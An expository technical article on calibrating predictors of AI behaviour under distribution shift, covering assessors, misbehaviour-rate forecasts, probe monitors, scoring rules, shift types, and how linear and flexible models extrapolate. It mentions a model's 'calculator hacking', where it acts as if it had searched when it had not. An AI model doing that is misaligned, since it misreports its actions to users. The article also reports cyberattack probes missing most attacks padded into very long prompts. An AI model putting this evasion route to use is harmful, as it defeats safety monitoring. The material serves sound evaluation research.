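# Calibrating Learned Models under Distribution Shift for AI Evaluation and Monitoring

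## What is predicted, and what changes between test and use

Calibration under distribution shift is the problem of keeping predicted probabilities accurate when people use a model on data that differ from the data they fitted it to. A weather forecaster whose "70% chance of rain" comes true seven times in ten in one city may do much worse after moving to another. AI evaluators fit statistical models to predict an AI system's behaviour, such as whether it will solve a task it has not yet attempted, how often it will misbehave after public release, and whether an ongoing conversation is harmful. They then apply these models to data that arrive later or come from a different source.

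Here, a *regressor* is any fitted model that maps features (measured properties of a case) to a predicted number or probability, whether it is a straight line or a large neural network. The *source data* are the data used to fit or calibrate the regressor, and the *target data* are the data it is used on.

### Three predictions about AI systems

An *assessor* predicts whether a given AI system will succeed on a given task. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, built assessors for 15 language models. They collected 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and had a language model rate each question on 18 scales of demand, such as how much logical reasoning or knowledge of social science it takes, plus one scale for how hard the answer is to guess. They fitted a random forest (an average over many decision trees) that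 maps the 19 ratings to the probability of a correct answer. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for such predictors, calls these assessors "anticipative" because they make the prediction before the assessed model sees the question.

Forecasts of misbehaviour predict its rate rather than individual cases. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 would misbehave in each of 20 ways, by having it respond to conversations that users had held with earlier models. One of the 20 was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000. The *production rate*, the frequency measured in real use after release, was 35.2 per 100,000.

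A *monitor* is a classifier that scores an AI system's inputs, outputs or internal activations for signs of harm. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained monitors to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their monitors are probes, which are small models that take as input a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt. The language model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, the operator can step in before the language model continues generating.

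### Bias, variance and noise

Suppose the outcome $y$ at input $x$ equals $f(x)$ plus noise that averages zero and has variance $\sigma^2(x)$. For a yes-or-no outcome, $f(x)$ is simply the probability of "yes". An evaluator draws a random source sample and fits a regressor $\hat f$ to it. Another sample would have produced a somewhat different $\hat f$, so the prediction at $x$ is itself random. *Bias* is the gap between the average prediction over all such samples and the truth. *Variance* is the spread of the predictions around their own average. The expected squared error at $x$ then splits into three parts:

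$$E[(y-\hat f(x))^2] = \big(E[\hat f(x)]-f(x)\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\hat f(x)) + \sigma^2(x)$$

The formula follows from writing the error as the sum of $(y-f)$, $(f-E\hat f)$ and $(E\hat f-\hat f)$. Squaring this sum gives the formula's three terms, plus cross-products. The cross-products average to zero because the noise in a new outcome is independent of the old sample and $E\hat f-\hat f$ has mean zero.

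Suppose a system solves tasks of some type 70% of the time, and assessors fitted on different samples predict 60% on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The squared bias is 0.01, the variance is 0.01, and the noise is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Nearly all the error is irreducible, which is one reason raw error figures for yes-or-no predictions are hard to interpret.

Rigid models, such as straight lines, tend towards high bias and low variance, and flexible models towards the opposite. All three terms depend on $x$. The error measured on held-out source data averages them over source inputs, while the error users experience averages them over target inputs. A region that is rare in the source contributes almost nothing to the measured error, even though the regressor has few data there to constrain it. If $f$ itself changes between test and use, the relevant bias is measured against the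 new $f$, and more source data won't remove it.

### Calibration, accuracy and ranking

A regressor is *calibrated* if, among the cases to which it assigns probability $q$, a fraction $q$ have the outcome: $P(y=1 \mid q)=q$ for every $q$ it outputs. *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, 2024) defines calibration relative to a particular data distribution, so a regressor can be certified as calibrated only for a specific population of cases.

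Accuracy is a different quantity, the share of verdicts that are correct once a threshold is set (say, predict success above 50%). It is nearly useless for rare events, because at a rate of 35.2 per 100,000, a classifier that never flags calculator hacking is right 99.96% of the time. Ranking quality is also distinct, and is usually measured by the *area under the ROC curve* (AUC, or AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means every positive case scores above every negative one.

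A predictor can easily have some of these properties and lack others. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered 84.3% of the questions in Zhou and colleagues' collection. A predictor that outputs 0.843 for every question is perfectly calibrated on that collection and has an accuracy of 84.3%, but its AUC is 0.5 and it is useless for deciding which questions to entrust to o1. Its calibration also depends on the mix of questions, so 0.843 is too high on a harder benchmark.

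The opposite failure is a good ranking with bad probabilities. Squaring every predicted probability turns 0.9 into 0.81 and 0.5 into 0.25 but leaves the order of the cases unchanged. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) states the general result that no strictly increasing transformation changes the AUC, and concludes that a preserved ranking is not evidence that the probabilities are correct. Afrin and Shihab worked with language-model judges, which estimate the probability that another model's answer is correct. Validating a monitor by AUC alone therefore doesn't show whether a score of 0.8 means an 80% probability.

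Shift can worsen a model's discrimination while barely changing its calibration. When Zhou and colleagues withheld whole benchmarks from fitting, the AUC of their assessor for o1 fell from 0.853 to 0.710, while its calibration error rose only from 0.011 to 0.015. The assessor's probabilities remained about right for groups of questions, but they separated o1's successes from its failures less well.

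The measures also get mixed up in reporting. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a plain-language account of the same assessor work, reports about 88% prediction accuracy on unfamiliar tasks for models like GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. The paper gives AUCs of 0.882 and 0.870 for those two models, on questions from familiar benchmarks. The 88% may well be an AUC, which would make it the chance of ordering a random pair of questions correctly, not the share of correct predictions.

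### Scoring probabilities

The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability $q$ and the outcome $y$, coded 0 or 1. *Log loss* is the mean of $-y\log q-(1-y)\log(1-q)$. Lower is better for both, and both are *proper*, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. Always answering 0.5 gives a Brier score of 0.25. The raw scores of the judges that Afrin and Shihab examined did worse, with an average Brier score of 0.414 over 448 transfers from one task domain to another.

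The Brier score mixes calibration with the ability to tell cases apart. A decomposition due to the meteorologist Allan Murphy, which *Beyond Confidence* (2026) applies to language models' ratings of their own answers, separates the two. Let $\pi$ be the base rate and $\eta(q)$ the observed frequency of the outcome among cases with prediction $q$:

$$\text{Brier} = E[(q-\eta(q))^2] - E[(\eta(q)-\pi)^2] + \pi(1-\pi)$$

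The first term is calibration error. The second is *resolution*, which measures how far the observed frequencies spread out from the base rate; higher is better. The last term is fixed by the data. The predictor that always outputs 0.843 has zero calibration error and zero resolution, which leaves a Brier score of 0.132. A predictor can therefore get a respectable-looking score using only the average.

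The choice between Brier score and log loss matters a great deal for rare events. The predicted rate of calculator hacking was 1.7 per 100,000, and the realized rate was 35.2. By the formulas above, assigning the predicted rate to every case instead of the realized rate raises the expected Brier score by about 0.03% and the expected log loss by about 23%. An evaluator who relied on the Brier score would barely notice the twenty-fold underestimate. Williams and colleagues scored their preregistered tests with a binomial likelihood, which is log loss in another form.

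*Expected calibration error* (ECE) tries to measure calibration alone. The analyst sorts $n$ predictions into bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$ and compares the observed frequency $A_m$ in each bin with the average prediction $C_m$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,|A_m - C_m|$$

The ECE depends on how the predictions are binned. Suppose a system solves 40 of 100 tasks with a predicted success probability of 0.6, and all of another 100 tasks with a predicted probability of 0.8. With a single bin, the average prediction and the success rate are both 0.7, so the ECE is zero. With two bins, one for each prediction, the ECE is 0.2. Too many bins inflate the ECE. If every case has its own bin, a perfectly calibrated prediction of 0.7 produces an ECE of 0.42 on average, because each outcome is either 0 or 1.

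Analysts also have to choose between bins of equal width and bins holding equal numbers of cases. Kivimäki and colleagues use 20 equal-count bins, which make the result less sensitive to the number of bins. Equal-width bins work badly for rare misbehaviour, because every prediction may be below 1% and fall in the same bin. No binning method helps much in small samples. Afrin and Shihab had 24 test items per domain and used four bins of six, and they interpret ECE only in aggregate, with Brier score and log loss as their main measures. A predictor that always gives the base rate also has a low ECE, so an ECE reported without a Brier score, log loss or AUC is weak evidence.

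### Three ways in which data change

Let $p_s(x,y)$ be the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes in the source, and $p_t(x,y)$ the one in the target. Each factors as $p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$ or as $p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$, and the standard types of shift differ in which factor stays the same from source to target.

Under *covariate shift*, $p_s(x)\neq p_t(x)$ but $p_s(y\mid x)=p_t(y\mid x)$. New users are the typical cause. For example, an assistant whose early customers were students asking about homework starts to attract lawyers. The chance of a correct answer to any particular question stays the same, and only the mix of questions changes. Covariate shift can still spoil calibration if the regressor's errors are concentrated in questions that used to be rare.

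Under *label shift*, $p_s(y)\neq p_t(y)$ but $p_s(x\mid y)=p_t(x\mid y)$. Kimura and Hino (2024) call this "target shift" in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*. Suppose people learn that a chatbot is useful for hacking, and the share of attackers rises from one conversation in 10,000 to one in 100, while attacks and innocent requests each look the same as before. By Bayes' rule, the odds of an attack are multiplied by about 101 for every input. If a calibrated monitor gave a conversation a 5% probability of being an attack before the change (odds of 1 to 19), the correct probability is now about 84%.

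Under *conditional shift*, also known as concept drift or concept shift, $p_s(y\mid x)\neq p_t(y\mid x)$. For example, the developer rewrites the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, and the same user message now gets a different reply. Label shift also changes $p(y\mid x)$, as in the jump from 5% to 84%, but it multiplies all the odds by one common factor, which an evaluator can estimate. A new system prompt may instead make the system safer on medical questions and less safe on legal ones, and data collected before the change can't show which topics will get safer and which less safe.

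Whether a change counts as covariate shift depends on what the evaluator includes in $x$. If $x$ includes the system prompt, a new prompt is a covariate shift, and a severe one because it never occurred in the source data.

Real deployments usually involve more than one type of shift. In the forecasts by Williams and colleagues, $x$ is a conversation up to the user's latest message and $y$ is whether the reply misbehaves. Users of the new model ask different things from users of the old one, which is covariate shift. The tools and software used to produce the test replies also differed from those in production, so the same conversation could lead to a different reply, which is conditional shift. To separate the two, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from the period of its predecessor, GPT-5.2, and from its own period. Comparing the misbehavior rates on these two sets isolates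 the change in conversations, and comparing the second rate with the production rate isolates the change in environment. The errors from the two shifts can point in opposite directions and partly cancel, so an accurate forecast may still contain both.

That experiment needed GPT-5.4's own traffic, which nobody has before release. Causes are even harder to separate in ordinary production data. The same team found that misbehaviour rates often vary more within the life of one model than between a model and its successor, but the system prompt was also updated in those periods, so it is impossible to tell from the rates alone whether the users or the instructions were responsible. Afrin and Shihab had to create pure cases artificially. For conditional shift, they kept the distribution of a judge's scores the same and inverted the relation between score and correctness, which a real change of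 domain is unlikely to do so neatly.

### Reweightable shift and extrapolation

The *support* of a distribution is, roughly, the set of inputs that can occur under it. If every input that occurs in the target can also occur in the source, evaluators can in principle correct for covariate shift by reweighting. The *importance weight* of an input is $w(x)=p_t(x)/p_s(x)$, and for any loss $\ell$, as Kimura and Hino show,

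$$E_t[\ell] = E_s[w(x)\,\ell]$$

because multiplying by $w$ turns $p_s(x)$ into $p_t(x)$ while $p(y\mid x)$ stays the same. If lawyers made up 10% of the source and make up 50% of the target, each lawyer's question counts five times and each student's question 5/9 of a time. If the source contained no lawyers, the weight would be a division by zero, and there would be no data to apply it to. The evaluator then has to *extrapolate*: to predict at inputs where the source distribution has no data, relying entirely on the shape that the regressor happens to take there.

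For their cyberattack monitor, Kramár and colleagues fitted most of their probes without any long prompts, using attacks of under 10,000 tokens (word fragments). They also tested the probes on attacks hidden in prompts padded with whole code repositories to near the model's limit of about a million tokens. The simplest probe, which averages a linear score over all tokens, missed 13.69% of the short attacks and 99.13% of the long ones. Reweighting the short prompts would not add any long ones to the training data.

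Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product*, define extrapolation by support, but note that Balestriero and colleagues instead require a test point to lie outside the *convex hull* of the training set, which is the set of all weighted averages of training points. The two definitions can disagree. If length is the only feature and the source holds only very short and very long prompts, a medium-length prompt lies inside the hull but outside the support. Conversely, features that follow a bell curve have unlimited support, so no new point can fall outside it, yet with hundreds of features nearly every new point falls outside the hull of any sample one could collect. The hull definition therefore counts almost all prediction with modern models as extrapolation, so the term no longer distinguishes the dangerous cases. The support definition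 tracks what matters for reweighting, although its boundary is blurry in practice because an input that occurs once in a billion source conversations is formally inside the support but missing from every realistic sample.

With few features, the two definitions mostly agree, and problems at the edge of the data are easy to spot. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) had language models estimate an AI agent's success rate on cybersecurity benchmarks from the results of other agents. The estimates were well calibrated, with an ECE between 1.6 and 4.1 percentage points. On CyberGym, the largest deviation occurred when the held-out agent outperformed every agent shown. Evaluators of frontier systems routinely face this situation, because they usually most want predictions for models that outperform all their predecessors.

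## Linear models outside the data they were fitted to

A linear model predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of features, $\hat f(x)=x^\top\hat\beta$, where $\hat\beta$ holds the fitted weights. The features can be nonlinear functions of a measurement, so a quadratic in one variable is also a linear model. An evaluator can work out exactly how the bias and variance of a linear model behave beyond the source data.

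Suppose an evaluator has data on $n$ AI systems, with capability scores $x$ spread evenly from 0 to 1. Each system has a measured outcome $y$, which equals $x^2$ plus independent noise with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The evaluator doesn't know this rule and wants to predict the outcome for a future system with $x=2$ by fitting either a straight line or a quadratic to the data.

### How noise reaches a prediction

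Let $X$ be the matrix with one row of features for each source case. Least squares picks the weights with the smallest sum of squared errors on the source, $\hat\beta=(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y$. If the truth is linear in the features, so that $y=X\beta+\varepsilon$, substituting for $y$ gives

$$\hat\beta=\beta+(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top\varepsilon$$

The fitted weights are therefore right on average, and their errors are weighted sums of the noise. With independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, their covariance matrix is $\sigma^2(X^\top X)^{-1}$, which is also the starting point of Lei, Hu and Lee (2021), in *Near-Optimal Linear Regression under Distribution Shift*. The prediction at a point $x_0$ then has variance

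$$\mathrm{Var}(x_0^\top\hat\beta)=\sigma^2\cdot x_0^\top(X^\top X)^{-1}x_0$$

The second factor is the *leverage* of $x_0$, the factor by which noise in the fitted data carries over to the prediction at $x_0$. It depends only on the inputs, so an evaluator can compute it before measuring any outcomes.

For a straight line with an intercept, the leverage at an input $x_0$ is $\frac1n\big(1+(x_0-\bar x)^2/s_x^2\big)$, where $\bar x$ and $s_x^2$ are the mean and variance of the source inputs. Inputs spread evenly over [0,1] have mean 1/2 and variance 1/12, so at $x_0=2$ the bracket equals $1+12\times1.5^2=28$. Of this, 1 comes from uncertainty about the line's height at the centre of the data, and 27 from uncertainty about its slope, which matters more further from the centre.

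Curved models have much higher leverage outside the data. For large $n$, the leverage multiplied by $n$ is:

| Model | $x=0.5$ | $x=1$ | $x=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 1 | 4 | 28 |
| Quadratic | 2.25 | 9 | 873 |
| Cubic | 2.25 | 16 | 28,656 |

The cubic has four times the leverage of the line at the edge of the data and about a thousand times the leverage of the line at $x=2$. With $\sigma=1$ and 1,000 source systems, the standard error of the prediction at $x=2$ is 0.17 for the line, 0.93 for the quadratic and 5.4 for the cubic. These figures measure only variance, so the line's prediction could still be biased despite its small standard error.

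### From one point to a whole target distribution

Most evaluators care about many target inputs, so they need the average leverage over the target. Let $\Sigma_S=E_S[xx^\top]$ be the matrix of average products of features in the source, and $\Sigma_T$ the same matrix for the target. For large $n$, $X^\top X$ is close to $n\Sigma_S$. Since $x_0^\top A x_0=\mathrm{tr}(A\,x_0x_0^\top)$ for any matrix $A$, averaging over target inputs gives

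$$\text{target risk}=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_T\Sigma_S^{-1}\big)$$

The risk is the expected squared error beyond the irreducible noise in a new outcome. The factor $\sigma^2/n$ is the noise variance divided by the number of source cases. $\Sigma_T$ describes how far the target inputs extend in each direction of feature space. $\Sigma_S^{-1}$ is large in directions where the source inputs hardly vary, because there the data only weakly constrain the weights. The trace, which is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, adds up the contributions of all directions.

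If both matrices have the same principal axes, the trace is $\sum_i t_i/s_i$, where $s_i$ and $t_i$ are the mean squares of the inputs along axis $i$ in the source and the target (their *spread*). Without shift, every ratio is 1 and the risk is $\sigma^2/n$ times the number of features. A feature with a hundred times as much spread in the target as in the source adds as much error as a hundred features that haven't shifted.

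In the running example, suppose the future systems have scores spread evenly from 1 to 2. The trace is then 14 for the line and 255 for the quadratic, compared with 2 and 3 without a shift. The quadratic therefore needs 85 times as much source data to predict as accurately on this target as on the source.

If the model is well-specified, meaning that some setting of its weights reproduces the true relation, no other method can avoid much of this error. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, studied maximum likelihood, which chooses the weights that make the observed data most probable and coincides with least squares when the noise is Gaussian. They proved that, once $n$ is large enough, its target risk is of the order given by the trace formula. They also proved that no other method, even one that uses information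 about the target inputs, improves on it by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

Their result also covers logistic regression, the standard linear model for yes-or-no outcomes. The matrices $\Sigma_S$ and $\Sigma_T$ become Fisher information matrices, which measure how much information the data contain about the weights. Each case's contribution to these matrices is multiplied by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is its probability of success. This factor is 0.25 at $p=0.5$ and about 0.01 at $p=0.01$, so a task that an AI system passes 1% of the time contributes about a twenty-fifth as much information as one it passes half the time. Even a large benchmark can therefore leave the weights poorly determined if its tasks are nearly impossible.

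### A line fitted to a curve

The line in the running example is misspecified, because no straight line equals $x^2$. With unlimited source data it converges to the line with the smallest average squared error over [0,1], which is $x-1/6$. At $x=2$ this line predicts 1.83, while the truth is 4. The quadratic gets 4 right on average, but its variance there is $873\sigma^2/n$ instead of $28\sigma^2/n$. The line's squared bias is $(4-1.83)^2\approx4.69$, so the quadratic has the smaller expected squared error only if

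$$\frac{873\sigma^2}{n}<4.69+\frac{28\sigma^2}{n},\qquad\text{that is,}\quad n>180\sigma^2$$

One might expect a much lower threshold for predictions within [0,1], where the quadratic's variance is far smaller. It is exactly the same. To see why, write $x^2$ as the best line plus a remainder:

$$x^2=\big(x-\tfrac16\big)+g(x),\qquad g(x)=x^2-x+\tfrac16$$

Over the source inputs, $g$ averages zero and is uncorrelated with $x$. For large $n$, fitting a quadratic therefore amounts to fitting the line and then separately estimating how much of $g$ to add. The mean square of $g$ over the source is 1/180, so this estimate has variance $180\sigma^2/n$. At any input $x_0$ where $g(x_0)\neq 0$, leaving $g$ out adds a squared bias of $g(x_0)^2$, and including it adds a variance of $180\sigma^2g(x_0)^2/n$. The quadratic therefore has lower expected squared error at every such $x_0$ when $n>180\sigma^2$.

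Moving from the source to $x=2$ multiplies both the simpler model's squared bias and the quadratic's added variance by 845. The squared bias rises from an average of 1/180 to 4.69, and the added variance rises from an average of $\sigma^2/n$ to $845\sigma^2/n$. With $\sigma=1$ and $n=180$, the typical error of either model is 0.13 over the source and 2.2 at $x=2$. An evaluator who chooses between the two by their error on held-out source data will also make the right choice for $x=2$. This example does not support the rule of thumb that simple models are safer for extrapolation, even though the quadratic's variance at $x=2$ is very large.

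This equivalence assumes that the true relation is a quadratic that still holds at $x=2$, that the noise variance is constant, and that $n$ is large enough for the sample to resemble the source distribution. It also assumes that the two models differ by a single term, with nothing else missing from the larger one. If the truth were $x^3$, the quadratic would be misspecified too. It would beat the line on the source when $n>80\sigma^2$, but at $x=2$ it would win when $n>27\sigma^2$, because its remaining bias there is half of the line's.

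Misspecification also causes errors when every target input lies inside the support. Suppose the target consists of systems scoring between 0.5 and 1. The best line for this range is about $1.5x-0.54$, which is steeper than $x-1/6$ and has one sixteenth of its mean squared misfit there. More source data won't move an ordinary fit to this line. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) shows that a misspecified regressor converges to the best approximation for the source inputs, and that this holds for flexible kernel methods as well as for straight lines. But the evaluator has outcomes for systems between 0.5 and 1, and with enough of them can see the curvature. They can then add the quadratic term, or use importance weights to give cases from the upper half more influence on the fit.

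### Two truths with the same source data

Now suppose the true value is $x^2$ up to $x=1$ and stays at 1 after that. A measure with a ceiling, such as the share of tasks solved, could behave like this. At $x=2$, the line still predicts 1.83 and now errs by 0.83, while the quadratic still predicts 4 and errs by 3. The line is now more accurate than the quadratic, although the source data are identical.

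This is still covariate shift, because the outcome depends on $x$ through one fixed rule. The source contains no cases from the region where the rule flattens, so more source data would make the evaluator more confident in the wrong answer. With $\sigma=1$ and $n=10{,}000$, the usual 95% confidence interval for the quadratic's prediction is about 4 ± 0.6, and with a million systems it is 4 ± 0.06. Both intervals exclude the true value of 1, because the formula for the interval is valid only if the quadratic continues.

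More data eventually settle which model is better inside the support, but the choice outside it rests on an assumption, and an evaluator can only state that assumption and work out what follows. For example, plentiful source data show that the curve has height 1 and slope 2 at $x=1$. If the slope then changes by at most 2 per unit of $x$, the value at $x=2$ must lie between 2 and 4. That range excludes both the line's prediction and the flat truth, so an evaluator who suspects a ceiling has to allow for a faster change in slope. Someone who knows that $y$ is a share of tasks can rule out 4 immediately, but that knowledge comes from the definition of $y$, not from the source outcomes. Regression trees and neural networks fitted to the same data also rely on such assumptions, though theirs are harder to identify.

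Making the model more expressive doesn't help either. Ge and colleagues suggest that modern models are expressive enough to be approximately well-specified. An evaluator could expand the quadratic by adding two features, both zero up to $x=1$ and equal to $(x-1)$ and $(x-1)^2$ beyond it. The enlarged model can represent both truths exactly, but the new features are zero for every source system, so the data can't determine their weights. $\Sigma_S$ then has no inverse, and the formula for the target risk no longer applies. Ge and colleagues' guarantee requires the source information matrix to be invertible, a condition that becomes harder to satisfy as a model gains features that matter only outside the support.

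Jacob Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, an early discussion of the problem in writing on AI alignment, also uses a line fitted to a quadratic. It distinguishes overfitting, where noise drives the fit because there are too few data, from misspecification error, which can persist with plenty of data because the best-fitting model differs from one situation to another. Steinhardt was mainly concerned with value learning, which means inferring what people want from what they do. A wrong model of human choice may predict the observed choices well and still lead to wrong conclusions about people's preferences, which then produce bad predictions in new circumstances. He proposed judging a fitted model by how well it predicts across many possible situations, but admitted that it was unclear how to train for situations nobody has observed.

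A commenter on Steinhardt's post objected that a capable learner wouldn't stay with a line when the data plainly follow a parabola, but would consider other curves and soon settle on the quadratic. That answers Steinhardt's example, where the curvature is visible in the data. It doesn't help with the ceiling, because both possible truths fit the source data equally well and a learner that considers every curve still can't rule either out. Another commenter pointed out that well-specified models can also fail when data are scarce, which is the variance problem that leverage measures.

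### Ridge penalties tuned on the wrong data

Evaluators often limit the variance of a linear model with *ridge regression*, which penalizes large weights. It chooses the weights $b$ that minimize

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(y_i-x_i^\top b\big)^2+\lambda\lVert b\rVert^2$$

A larger ridge penalty $\lambda$ lowers variance and adds bias. Along a principal axis with source spread $s$, ridge multiplies the least-squares weight by $s/(s+\lambda)$, so it shrinks weights most in the directions where the source inputs vary least.

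This can cause large errors if the target varies a lot in one of those directions. Suppose a monitor is trained almost entirely on short prompts, so its prompt-length feature has variance 0.01, and $\lambda=0.1$. A feature with variance 1 keeps 91% of its weight, but prompt length keeps 9%. If $\beta$ is the true weight on length, the lost weight adds only $0.008\beta^2$ to the squared error on the source, but $0.83\beta^2$ on a target where length has variance 1.

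The usual way to choose $\lambda$ is *cross-validation*: fit the model on part of the source data with several penalties, measure the errors on the rest, repeat with other splits, and keep the penalty with the smallest error. This estimates the error on source inputs. Whether the chosen penalty also suits the target depends on the true weights. Along an axis with true weight $\beta$, source spread $s$ and target spread $t$, the expected squared error is

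$$t\cdot\frac{\lambda^2\beta^2+\sigma^2s/n}{(s+\lambda)^2}$$

The first term in the numerator is bias and the second is variance. The error is smallest at $\lambda=\sigma^2/(n\beta^2)$, which does not depend on either spread. If the true weights are of similar size in all directions, the same penalty is therefore best for every direction and any target. Lei and colleagues prove a version of this for weights drawn from a normal distribution with the same variance in every direction. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, extend the result to problems with more features than cases. They conclude that tuning on the source is safe under this assumption, but add that the assumption is rarely realistic.

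When the true weights differ, each direction has its own best penalty and $\lambda$ is a compromise. Cross-validation chooses the $\lambda$ that suits the source. Wang (2023), in *Pseudo-Labeling for Kernel Ridge Regression under Covariate Shift*, shows this in a small simulation with a wavy curve on [0,1]. Five sixths of the 250 source cases were in the lower half of the interval, and five sixths of the target was in the upper half. Of three penalties, the medium one did best on the source, with an error of 0.013 against 0.021 for the small one. The small penalty did best on the target, with an error of 0.017 against 0.024 for the medium one, because the medium penalty smoothed the curve too much where source data were sparse.

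The best penalty for the target can also be larger. In *On Regularization Parameter Estimation under Covariate Shift*, Kouw and Loog (2016) fitted a linear classifier to 100 cases from two overlapping classes, each with variance 1. Validation on the source always gave a penalty of about 4. The best penalty for the target was 102 when both classes had variance 2 in the target, and 296 when they had variance 4. Validation with exact importance weights gave only 46 and 77, and Kouw and Loog concluded that reweighting is not enough.

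The experiment, as described, supports that conclusion less well than it seems to, because widening the classes also changes the probability of each class at a given $x$. The log odds fall from $2x$ to $2x/v$, where $v$ is the new variance. This is conditional shift, which importance weights aren't designed to correct. The set-up implies a best penalty of about $100(v-1)$, or 100 and 300 in the two cases, close to what they found. If the class probabilities at each $x$ had stayed fixed, the best penalties would have been roughly 40 and 100, and the weights would have come much closer to them. The experiment does show that validation on source data can choose a penalty that is wrong by a large factor, with no sign of the error.

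The running example shows the same dependence on unseen outcomes. Rescale the slope and curvature terms so that both have spread 1 in the source, and leave the intercept unpenalized. The quadratic's average prediction at $x=2$ is then

$$\frac13+\frac{11/3}{1+\lambda}$$

where 1/3 is the average source outcome. If $x^2$ continues beyond the data, the best penalty is about $22.5\sigma^2/n$ for the source and $65\sigma^2/n$ for $x=2$. Using the source's penalty is a mild mistake, which raises the expected squared error at $x=2$ by about 12% when $n=180\sigma^2$. Both penalties go to zero as data accumulate. If the truth levels off at 1, cross-validation still sends the penalty to zero and the prediction to 4, while a penalty of 4.5 would have given exactly 1. And if the truth bends upwards and reaches 6, the best penalty is −0.35, which enlarges the weights.

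Patil and colleagues show that distribution shift can make a negative ridge penalty optimal in realistic problems. When there are fewer features than cases, covariate shift alone never does this. The true weights must change, for example by all doubling in the target. When there are more features than cases, covariate shift can be enough if noise is low and the target varies mainly in directions with large true weights. A negative penalty helps here because it undoes some of the shrinkage that occurs even without a penalty, when least squares picks the smallest weights that fit the data perfectly. They also predicted the values of handwritten digits from images and created a shift by removing some digits from the test set. The best penalty was 1.03 with all digits present, 0.48 without the 4s, zero without the 3s and 4s, and −0.48 without the 2s, 3s and 4s. Most software for tuning ridge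 regression never tries negative penalties.

Evaluators who have target inputs but no target outcomes can use Wang's method. It splits the source data in two, fits candidate models with different penalties on one half, and fits a single model with a very small penalty on the other. The single model's predictions at the target inputs then serve as stand-in outcomes for choosing among the candidates. These stand-ins are noisy, but Wang proves that noise in them harms the choice much less than bias does. In his simulation, the method did about as well as choosing with the true target values. It depends on the lightly penalized model being roughly right at the target inputs, which is reasonable where source data are sparse. At $x=2$, though, the stand-in outcome would be about 4 whether or not the truth levels off at 1. A few measured target outcomes are better for choosing the penalty when they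 are available. In their simulations of covariate shift, Lei and colleagues had 2,000 source cases and set aside 200 labelled target cases purely for tuning the penalties.

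## Flexible models outside the data they were fitted to

Regression trees, Gaussian processes and neural networks can fit almost any curve within the range of the source data, so an evaluator doesn't have to choose between a line and a quadratic in advance. Outside that range, their predictions depend on their mathematical form. In the running example, where outcomes follow $x^2$ and the source scores lie between 0 and 1, these models make nearly the same predictions within the source range, but at $x=2$ their predictions range from about 0.3 to 3.

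### How each form continues

A regression tree divides the inputs into intervals, called leaves, and predicts the average source outcome in each. The last leaf has no upper end, so all larger inputs get the same prediction. If the source cases in that leaf score between 0.9 and 1, the prediction is 0.90, and it approaches 1 as the leaf narrows. Random forests average many trees, so their predictions also stay constant beyond the last split. In the assessors of Zhou and colleagues, once a task's rating on some demand exceeds the highest split on that scale, raising the rating further doesn't change the predicted probability of success.

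A *Gaussian process* treats the unknown function as a random draw from a distribution over functions. The evaluator chooses the mean $m$ of that distribution and a kernel $k$, which says how strongly the function's values at two inputs are correlated. The fitted prediction is

$$\hat f(x_0)=m+\sum_i\alpha_i\,k(x_0,x_i)$$

where the weights $\alpha_i$ come from the source outcomes. A standard kernel is $e^{-(x-x')^2/2\ell^2}$, which is close to zero for inputs more than a few length scales $\ell$ apart. With $\ell=0.2$, the correlation between $x=2$ and the nearest source case is about four in a million. Unless the weights are enormous, the sum vanishes and the prediction returns to $m$. If the evaluator set $m$ to the average source outcome, that is 1/3. The model's uncertainty also returns to its prior value, which is a useful warning, but the width of the interval is then just what the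 evaluator assumed before seeing any data.

A neural network with one hidden layer computes

$$f(x)=c+\sum_j a_j\,\phi(w_jx+b_j)$$

where $\phi$ is the activation function. The most familiar choice is the ReLU, $\phi(z)=\max(0,z)$, which has a single kink and is straight on either side of it. Beyond the last kink of all its units, the network is a straight line. If that line keeps the curve's slope at the edge of the data, which is 2, the prediction at $x=2$ is 3.

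Networks built from tanh, an S-shaped function, level off outside the range of their training data (earlier work reported in Belcak and Wattenhofer, 2022, *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks*). The value they level off at can be far from the outcomes at the edges of the data. In *Exactness at Inference* (2026), Rocha, Dutra and colleagues fitted a network of sigmoid units, also S-shaped, to $x^2$ on [−3,3]. The function equals 9 at both edges, but the network levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

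The table compares idealised predictions at $x=2$ under the two continuations from the previous section, assuming plentiful data. It leaves out tanh networks because their plateau depends on the particular fit.

| Model | Prediction | Error if $x^2$ continues (truth 4) | Error if the curve stays at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, $m=1/3$ | 0.33 | 3.67 | 0.67 |
| Tree | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Line | 1.83 | 2.17 | 0.83 |
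| ReLU network | 3 | 1 | 2 |
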